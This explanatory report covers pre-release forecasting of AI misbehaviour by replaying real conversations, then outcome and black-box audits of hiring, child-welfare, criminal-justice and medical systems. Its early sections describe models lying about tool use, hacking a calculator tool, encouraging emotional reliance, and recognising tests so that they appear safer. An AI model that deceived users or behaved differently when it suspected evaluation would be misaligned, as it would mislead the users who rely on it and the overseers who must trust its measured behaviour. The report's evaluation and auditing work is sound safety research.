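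Deployment simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises this subset because large changes matter most for a decision to release, but a developer cannot know beforehand which categories will belong to it. Still, a forecast of no change can never give a warning, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The method therefore seems more useful for warning of problems than for making precise estimates, provided that somebody investigates the warnings and does not treat their absence as proof of safety.

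Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Deployment simulation still estimated rates better than the challenging prompts did, but Williams and colleagues no longer describe that result as confirmatory.

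### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people start asking different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying conversations from after GPT-5.4's release.

The researchers measured the error from the environment by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed answers to the new conversations with its real answers from the same period. The model and the kinds of conversation were the same, so any gap had to come from the simulation's software and tools. They measured the error from the prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed answers to the old conversations with its replayed answers to the new ones, in the same environment. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel when one is too high and the other too low.

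The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment alone must have distorted the calculator-hacking forecast at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed.

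OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, supports this explanation. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of only 1.2. However, OpenAI did not check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this report, because the simulation had changed so much that it thought a fair comparison infeasible. Much of the method's value comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes, so this omission weakens the case for trusting it.

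### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, can make the model look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain few such clues because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

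Realistic tests are harder to build for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown a real and a simulated record and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

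OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that newer models can still suspect they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

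When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, although it cannot rule out suspicion that a model never wrote down. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that unexpected events can trigger suspicion. Such events, including tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them, also occur in real use.

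### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also used the public data to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

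Outsiders are at a further disadvantage because they usually cannot see a model's internal reasoning, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. With this reasoning hidden, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as in the other categories. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

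Outsiders can use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 chats with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Their ranking agreed with one based on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, on 53 of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. The agreement may also reflect common faults, such as invented facts, more than rare, dangerous ones.

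### What the forecasts leave out

Simulation still cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happened once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes searching for prompts that cause severe failures, then estimating how probable such prompts are under a stated reference distribution. It applied this method to 12 models to study answers that consume excessive computing resources. The resulting probability applies to real users only if their prompts resemble the reference distribution.

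Even an accurate forecast counts fabricated medical facts, for example, and not the readers who stop taking a medicine because of them.

Most of the simulations also stop after a single reply, so they cannot show how a relationship develops as the user and the new model respond to each other. The new model encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast, though there is no evidence that stopping after one reply caused the error. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

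The main study also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, products other companies build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people are more likely to choose a temporary chat when they ask about their immigration status or HIV, the forecasts will underrepresent conversations about these topics.

Williams and colleagues report rates by model and type of misbehaviour, but not by language, country or community. The "hate" category combines abuse of every protected group, so abuse of a single group could account for most of its rise from 17.9 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies.

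A breakdown would also need far more data. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a community that accounted for 1% would have 7,000. If none of those contained a given kind of misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the community's rate at about 43 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's overall rate was below that in 14 of the 20 categories, so finding no cases in those categories would not show that the community's rate was as low as the overall rate.

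## How does an outcome audit work?

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model will misbehave, but not what happens to the people who receive its answers. An outcome audit investigates that once the system is in use, usually from the operator's own records. The work has seven steps:

1. Name the decision and the people it affects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends asking who could get hurt and how, and taking one use of the system at a time.
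2. Choose the outcome. In hiring it could be the software's recommendation, the interview, the job offer or the person's performance a year later.
3. Choose the unit of comparison, such as one job, one employer or every customer of a software company.
4. Obtain the records of scores, decisions, later events and, where they exist, people's group membership.
5. Compute the disparities between groups and check whether chance could explain them.
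6. Look for the cause, which may lie in the data, the model's target, the threshold or the way staff use the scores.
7. Report the findings, including whom the records leave out.

Two auditors with the same records can reach opposite verdicts if they choose different outcomes or different units.

### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

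Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in the company's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it rejected 41.8% of applications.

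This audit uses the recommendation as its outcome because Bommasani and colleagues could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. They also cite research on smaller applicant pools, where recruiters shortlisted 18–31% of the people whom software had ranked in the bottom half. The assumption is therefore less safe for jobs with few applicants.

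To test for adverse impact, let *s*₁ be the selection rate of the group of interest and *s*₂ that of the most selected group, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants. The impact ratio is

*r* = *s*₁ / *s*₂

and the z-test compares the gap between the two rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*z* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

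Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact if *r* is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96. If the two groups had equal chances, a gap that large in either direction would turn up about one time in 20.

Suppose a model recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%) and 120 of 200 white applicants (60%). The impact ratio is 0.75, but *z* is only about 1.75, so the position does not count as showing adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* rises to 5.5 and the position does count.

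Pymetrics passed easily when all positions were combined. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had published similar results. But US guidelines apply the test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They also corrected for the number of tests, because some of the several hundred positions would fail by chance.

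| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 10.6% figure for Black applicants represents 82 of the 772 positions. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications for these positions, about a quarter of all their applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group for each position, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The true totals are probably higher, since about 60% of all applicants had no recorded race.

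Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how an average can hide a racial disparity, with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 35 Black and 55 white applicants for the finance jobs. Each group receives 105 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall impact ratio is 1, but the ratio in finance is 0.64.

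Reversals that large were rare at pymetrics, where almost no positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. More likely, the many positions with a small gap outweighed the minority with a large one in the overall figure. Either way, an employer that bought the software because of the overall figure would have learned little about the job it was filling. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the company to be an example of best practice because its published audits showed no measurable bias.

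New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and the city's official worked example appears to combine data from different positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position instead.

Checks during development had not prevented the problem. The company tried to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. A model that meets such a constraint on its training data can still violate it when assessing the people who apply for a particular job.

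### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow the same person across employers, which a single company's records would not allow. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴), as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten (0.418¹⁰). These figures are rough because some jobs are more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications. They ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which researchers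 had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that were unlikely to share a single vendor. In that experiment, the share of invented applicants rejected everywhere matched the baseline.

One likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so a poor session could count against later applications too. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one employer, though few people applied to two employers that shared a model.

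Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they cannot rule out that the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose. They did have pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But when the simulated applicants applied only to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to push the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent of one another.

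*Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, a blog post by the recruiter placementist, objects that commentators have generalised from one game-based product to all hiring software. It adds that 84% of the applicants applied to one position and 0.02% to ten. If so, about 670 people applied to ten, and the 4% of them who were rejected everywhere number fewer than 30. The Stanford study is good evidence that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people, but it cannot show how many job-seekers this shuts out of work, partly because most job-seekers also apply to employers that use other software.

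### A risk score for children

An audit of a child-welfare system in Latin America shows why the choice of measure matters as much as the unit of comparison. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the audit, which the auditing organisation Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for the system. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including education and criminal records. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

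The system's reported "area under the curve" was 0.94. This means that if we randomly pick one child whom the authorities later separated from their family and one whom they did not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. But separation is rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000, and at the alert threshold the model detected 73% of separations. These figures imply the following results for every 100,000 children.

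| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Precision is 219 out of 5,000, or about 4.4%. This is much better than random selection, since flagging 5% of children at random would find only 15 of the 300. But a caseworker told that the model is "94% accurate" might trust an alert that is wrong more than 95% of the time, or ignore a child the model has missed.

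Strictly, the 0.94 does not depend on how rare separation is, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that rarity inflates it. It could be just as high if half of all children were separated, so staff cannot use it to work out the number of false alarms. Eticas recommended telling staff the detection rate instead. From that they would learn about the 81 missed children but not the 4,781 false alarms, so they also need to know the precision. How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the family is then offered help or investigated.

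Even these figures do not cover everyone. The system scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information every month, but the developers had left both groups out of training and testing, so nobody could say how well it worked for them.

Eticas also compared groups and found that indigenous children received higher predicted risk than other children (1.0 against 0.78 on the audit's disparity scale), although the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model. Other variables evidently carried some of the same information, and the exclusion made the disparity harder to monitor. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so the records probably contain less about them. An auditor cannot determine from the ratio alone whether fewer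 alerts mean less intrusion into migrant families or that children in danger get no help.

Outsiders cannot check the analysis, because Eticas's report was never released and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country. Before the audit, Eticas had publicly warned that the model would detect poverty. In the audit, it found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. That fits the warning, but the same pattern would appear if hardship itself led to more separations.

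### Proxy targets

A deeper problem with the child-welfare model is that a separation is not the harm the system is supposed to prevent. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that this target was chosen over other candidates because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The 219 children "found" are therefore those who resemble the agency's past cases, and some of the 4,781 "false alarms" may have needed help.

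A proxy target is a recorded quantity that a system predicts in place of what its operator cares about. The best-known example comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts how a 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm predicted future health costs instead of medical need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. With a closer measure of need, the share of patients selected for extra care who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

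Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and rarely sees a doctor. Her care costs $5,000 a year and the other patient's costs $8,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank her lower, and an auditor who checks its predictions against next year's bills will find no error. The *Science* researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a different outcome, how ill the patients were.

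Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should establish who chose a system's objective, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. To the objection that auditors should not make public policy, they reply that choosing the objective is already a policy choice, and the audit only makes it visible. The auditor still has to find a better outcome to measure, and most candidates also have faults. Diagnoses, for example, also depend on seeing a doctor. It is therefore safer to compare the scores with several outcomes than to rely on any one of them.

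### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

Auditors who agree on the outcome may still disagree about which errors to compare. In the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, ProPublica objected to unequal false positive rates, while the developer defended the score as calibrated. Vadlamani and colleagues report that AVOIR, a tool for auditing fairness, supported both claims.

An invented example shows how that can happen. In both groups below, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. The only underlying difference is that 40% of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

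| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| High scores | 500 | 250 |
| People with high scores who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low scores | 500 | 750 |
| People with low scores who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend but have high scores | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

Because more people in group A reoffend, a calibrated tool has to give more of its members high scores, and 40% of those scores are mistakes. The false positive rate is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is also smaller in group A, at 600. Group A's false positive rate is therefore more than twice as high as the other group's.

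Moving 286 of group A's high scorers, chosen at random, into the low-risk category would bring the group's rate down to 14%. But about 35% of group A's low scorers would then reoffend, against 20% of group B's, so a low score would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups. Amsterdam faced the same conflict with Smart Check.

Some disparities involve no such conflict. Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a tool that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may deteriorate, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a precision of 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women. The tool also missed too many cases among women of that age, with a disparity ratio of 1.43, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. Raising the alert threshold for young women would probably improve precision but miss more cases, and lowering it would do the opposite.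 When both kinds of error are worse for the same group, the model probably has less useful information about that group, although with a sample this small the gap could be due to chance.

### From disparity to unfairness

A gap between groups' selection rates does not prove that a system treats anyone unfairly. Suppose 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another can do a job. A perfect test would select exactly those people, but its impact ratio would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

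In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel raises this objection to the guidelines behind the rule. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for disparities alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

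Under US employment law, however, a disparity alone does not make a practice unlawful. A case that reaches trial has three stages. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says the central question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law.

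The main disagreement is over how much the employer must prove. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that tests are job-related and accept any rational business purpose, which would leave the complainant to prove most of the case. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC's planned partial rescission of the guidelines, projected to take effect in January 2027, would not bind other agencies, according to The National Law Review.

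The hiring study provides evidence only for the first stage. Bommasani and colleagues say that adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not necessarily mean the employer broke the law. They could not tell whether the models picked good workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. The evidence also doesn't establish that differences in suitability explain the gap, because that explanation requires game scores to predict job performance. The models learned to tell current employees from random people, not good employees from bad ones.

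The objection that groups differ in their underlying rates also assumes that the records measure those rates accurately. In the health-cost case, Black patients did cost less, but because of unequal access to care. Likewise, if a benefits office investigates one group more closely, it will record more fraud in that group even if every group cheats equally often. An auditor cannot tell from the child-welfare records whether indigenous children face more danger or whether the agency separates them more readily in the same circumstances. To find out, the auditor would need evidence that does not depend on the agency's decisions, such as an independent survey of children's welfare.

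### Evaluate impacts or models?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude from their work that auditors should "evaluate impacts, not models." They argue that a system can pass every benchmark and still fail the people it serves, and that what happened to those people is usually more informative than the model's outputs. Auditors also need less access than companies suggest, because they can learn a great deal from outcome data, users' reports and experiments without seeing the model's internal settings.

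One weakness of outcome audits is that the evidence arrives after people have been hurt. Bommasani and colleagues published their findings in 2026 about applications that ended in 2022, too late to help anyone the software had turned down. Vadlamani and colleagues add that the true outcome may become known late or not at all. For example, nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

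The child-welfare audit supports this reply. Most of what Eticas reported came from the model's design and its predictions on past records, not from what happened to children after an alert. The developers could have calculated the precision of 4.4% before launch, and they already knew which children they had left out of the training data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report no findings on impact, such as whether an alert led to useful help or to a needless separation.

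An operator can also use the measures of an outcome audit before a system affects anyone. The pymetrics models always gave the same score for the same game results, so the company could have run each new model on earlier applicants and calculated the impact ratio before using it. Later applicants might have differed from that sample, so the result would have been a forecast to check against the first few hundred real applications. The case for evaluating impacts is strongest where such a test cannot help, as with the effect of a caseworker's visit on a family. Operators are also least likely to have data on such effects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that developers have no incentive to collect the data, and that the organisations using the systems often lack the means.

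## How do outsiders audit a system without its records?

Pymetrics opened its records to researchers under a data agreement, but most operators have little reason to do the same. Without records, journalists, academics and campaigners have to work out what a system does from whatever they can see or obtain. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes the basic method as "systematically probing those systems and measuring their outputs".

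Outsiders without a system's records have what auditors call black-box access, meaning they see only what goes in and what comes out. White-box access extends to the model's internals and training, while grey-box access lies in between and may include documentation and supervised tests. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and civil society groups typically have only black-box access. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add in *AI auditing* that auditors with no contract with the company risk retaliation from it and attacks on their methods.

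### Changing one attribute at a time

In a paired test, an auditor gives a system two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an applicant's name, and compares the answers. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious résumés to employers. The method can isolate the effect of a name, which is hard to do with an operator's records because real applicants differ in many ways.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

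Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. If names make no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone produces a χ² above 3.84 about one time in 20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so χ² is about 186. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. An earlier experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

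Later models did not repeat the result, as these examples from two model families show. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | Release | Gap (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | No |

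Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for the number of tests. None significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that an audit of one model is a poor guide to its successor. The two Llama models, released four months apart, differed by almost three points.

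Auditors need large samples to detect small gaps. The standard error of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was about 0.16 points with 24,024 pairs. It would be about 0.76 points with 1,000 pairs and the same share of disagreements, so an auditor would probably miss a gap the size of GPT-4o mini's. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of paired tests for AI agents, reports a small group effect that the same design could not detect with half the data.

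### When the answers are random

Two applications can also get different answers by chance. If a model says "yes" to an application 90% of the time, two identical requests will get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An auditor who changed the applicant's name and saw 18% of the decisions flip would have no evidence of bias. Auditors therefore need to resend some prompts unchanged and measure how often the answer flips, a rate they call the noise floor.

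An AI system's decisions can vary considerably even when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of clinical agents built on six models, in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. They also cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, where changing the patient's gender flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The tasks differed, so subtracting the first figures from the second would not isolate the effect of gender, but chance could account for much of that effect at the lower end of the range.

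Gao and colleagues switched off random sampling, but this does not remove all randomness. The remaining chance flips should add about equally to *b* and *c*, so they would make a gap harder to detect but would not create one.

Randomness also affects how an auditor should spend a limited number of queries. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often a model says "yes", and sends *m* different prompts *k* times each. The variance of the average answer is

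between-prompt variance / *m* + within-prompt variance / (*mk*)

The between-prompt variance measures how much the model's typical answer differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance measures how much its answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.16, which would fit a model that says "yes" about 72% of the time overall. With 1,000 queries, the auditor could choose either of these designs:

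| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 prompts, ten times each | 0.0004 + 0.00016 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 0.00004 + 0.00016 | 0.014 |

With ten repeats per prompt, an auditor would need 280 prompts, or 2,800 queries, to match the second design. Repeats reduce only the error from variation within prompts, so with 100 prompts the standard error cannot fall below 0.02, however many times each is repeated.

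The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. A thousand slight rewordings of 100 questions would give little more information than the original 100. Repeating prompts is still useful for measuring the noise floor and for finding answers that a prompt produces only rarely. It also helps when good prompts are scarce, as with the 50 pain cases written by clinicians that Young and Matthews used, which nobody could easily expand to 1,000.

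### Do paired results hold up?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job and loan applications and emergency patients, under names that signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white-named ones (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more).

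Gao and colleagues found gaps of a point or more in favour of Black names in some models, but these gaps did not reappear. This is not a strict replication, because the two audits used different applications and shared only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and the shortlisting figure is an average across all five models.

An audit may find no disparity because it is too insensitive to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the sensitivity of their audit by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 places, but could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against large biases than against small ones.

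The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names seemed to. In rankings of four, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places. An auditor who always listed the candidate with the white-sounding name first could have mistaken this advantage for racial bias.

In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model and settings made a far larger difference. The white male patient used as the reference received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another. The opioid results in the first of their two studies were too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups.

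Names may be a poor way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and the law, and signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or dialect. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while labels and dialect often did. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others. A test that uses names and finds no bias is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats people who write in African American English.

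A paired test cannot find a disparity that arises from something the auditor did not vary. For example, changing the names on pymetrics applications would not have revealed the models' adverse impact, because they scored only game results.

### Test accounts and donated data

A social media feed depends on the account's history, so auditors test it with automated accounts, often called sock puppets, instead of paired prompts, which work poorly here. An auditor might register one set of accounts as 13-year-olds and another as 30-year-olds, then use a script to make both watch the same videos. The auditor records what the platform recommends to each set, and runs several identical accounts to measure how much recommendations vary by chance.

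The formula for repeated queries applies here too, with accounts in place of prompts. Twenty accounts that each load 500 videos may provide much less information than 10,000 independent observations, because an early recommendation can influence all the later ones on that account.

Auditors can use test accounts to see how a platform responds to a known pattern of behaviour, but not to learn how many real people behave that way. A script that watches every video to the end also behaves unlike a real teenager. The platform's terms may forbid fake accounts, and its security software may block them.

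Outsiders can study real use through data donation, in which volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, or download their own history and give researchers a copy. But volunteers are not typical users, and they may hold back their most sensitive conversations. Donated data can also reveal a pattern without showing its cause. If women see fewer adverts for well-paid jobs than men do, the cause could be the advertisers' choices, the women's browsing or the platform's algorithm. An auditor can then use test accounts to check one explanation at a time.

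### Getting hold of records

Public-records laws let outsiders request documents from government bodies. ProPublica used one to obtain two years of COMPAS scores from the Broward County sheriff, then matched them to court records by name and date of birth. This gave it evidence of what happened to real defendants, which it could not have obtained by testing the software. But these laws often do not cover private companies, officials may withhold trade secrets and personal information, and agencies cannot release records they never kept.

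A case described by Galdon Clavell and Magaard shows how much an audit can depend on access. Police in Buenos Aires were allowed to use facial recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge, and the court ordered technical examinations. These revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and in 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional. An outsider testing the software with photographs might have measured its accuracy, but would not have learned whom officials were searching for.

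In Salta, Argentina, the government used a system to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed it from its published method, without the operator's cooperation. They found bias in the database and contamination in the training data. Contamination usually means that some cases appear in both the training and test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. A reconstruction can reveal a faulty design, but not what officials did with the predictions or what happened to the girls.

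In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that decides whether entries in different government databases refer to the same person. A poor family could lose its benefits if a wrong match made it appear to own somebody else's car. The authorities refused access, so Amnesty published its proposed method and its human rights findings instead. It could not determine whether the software made wrong matches often or rarely.

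### Legal access for researchers

Some companies used to provide data voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that without such access, researchers cannot check whether new safety measures work.

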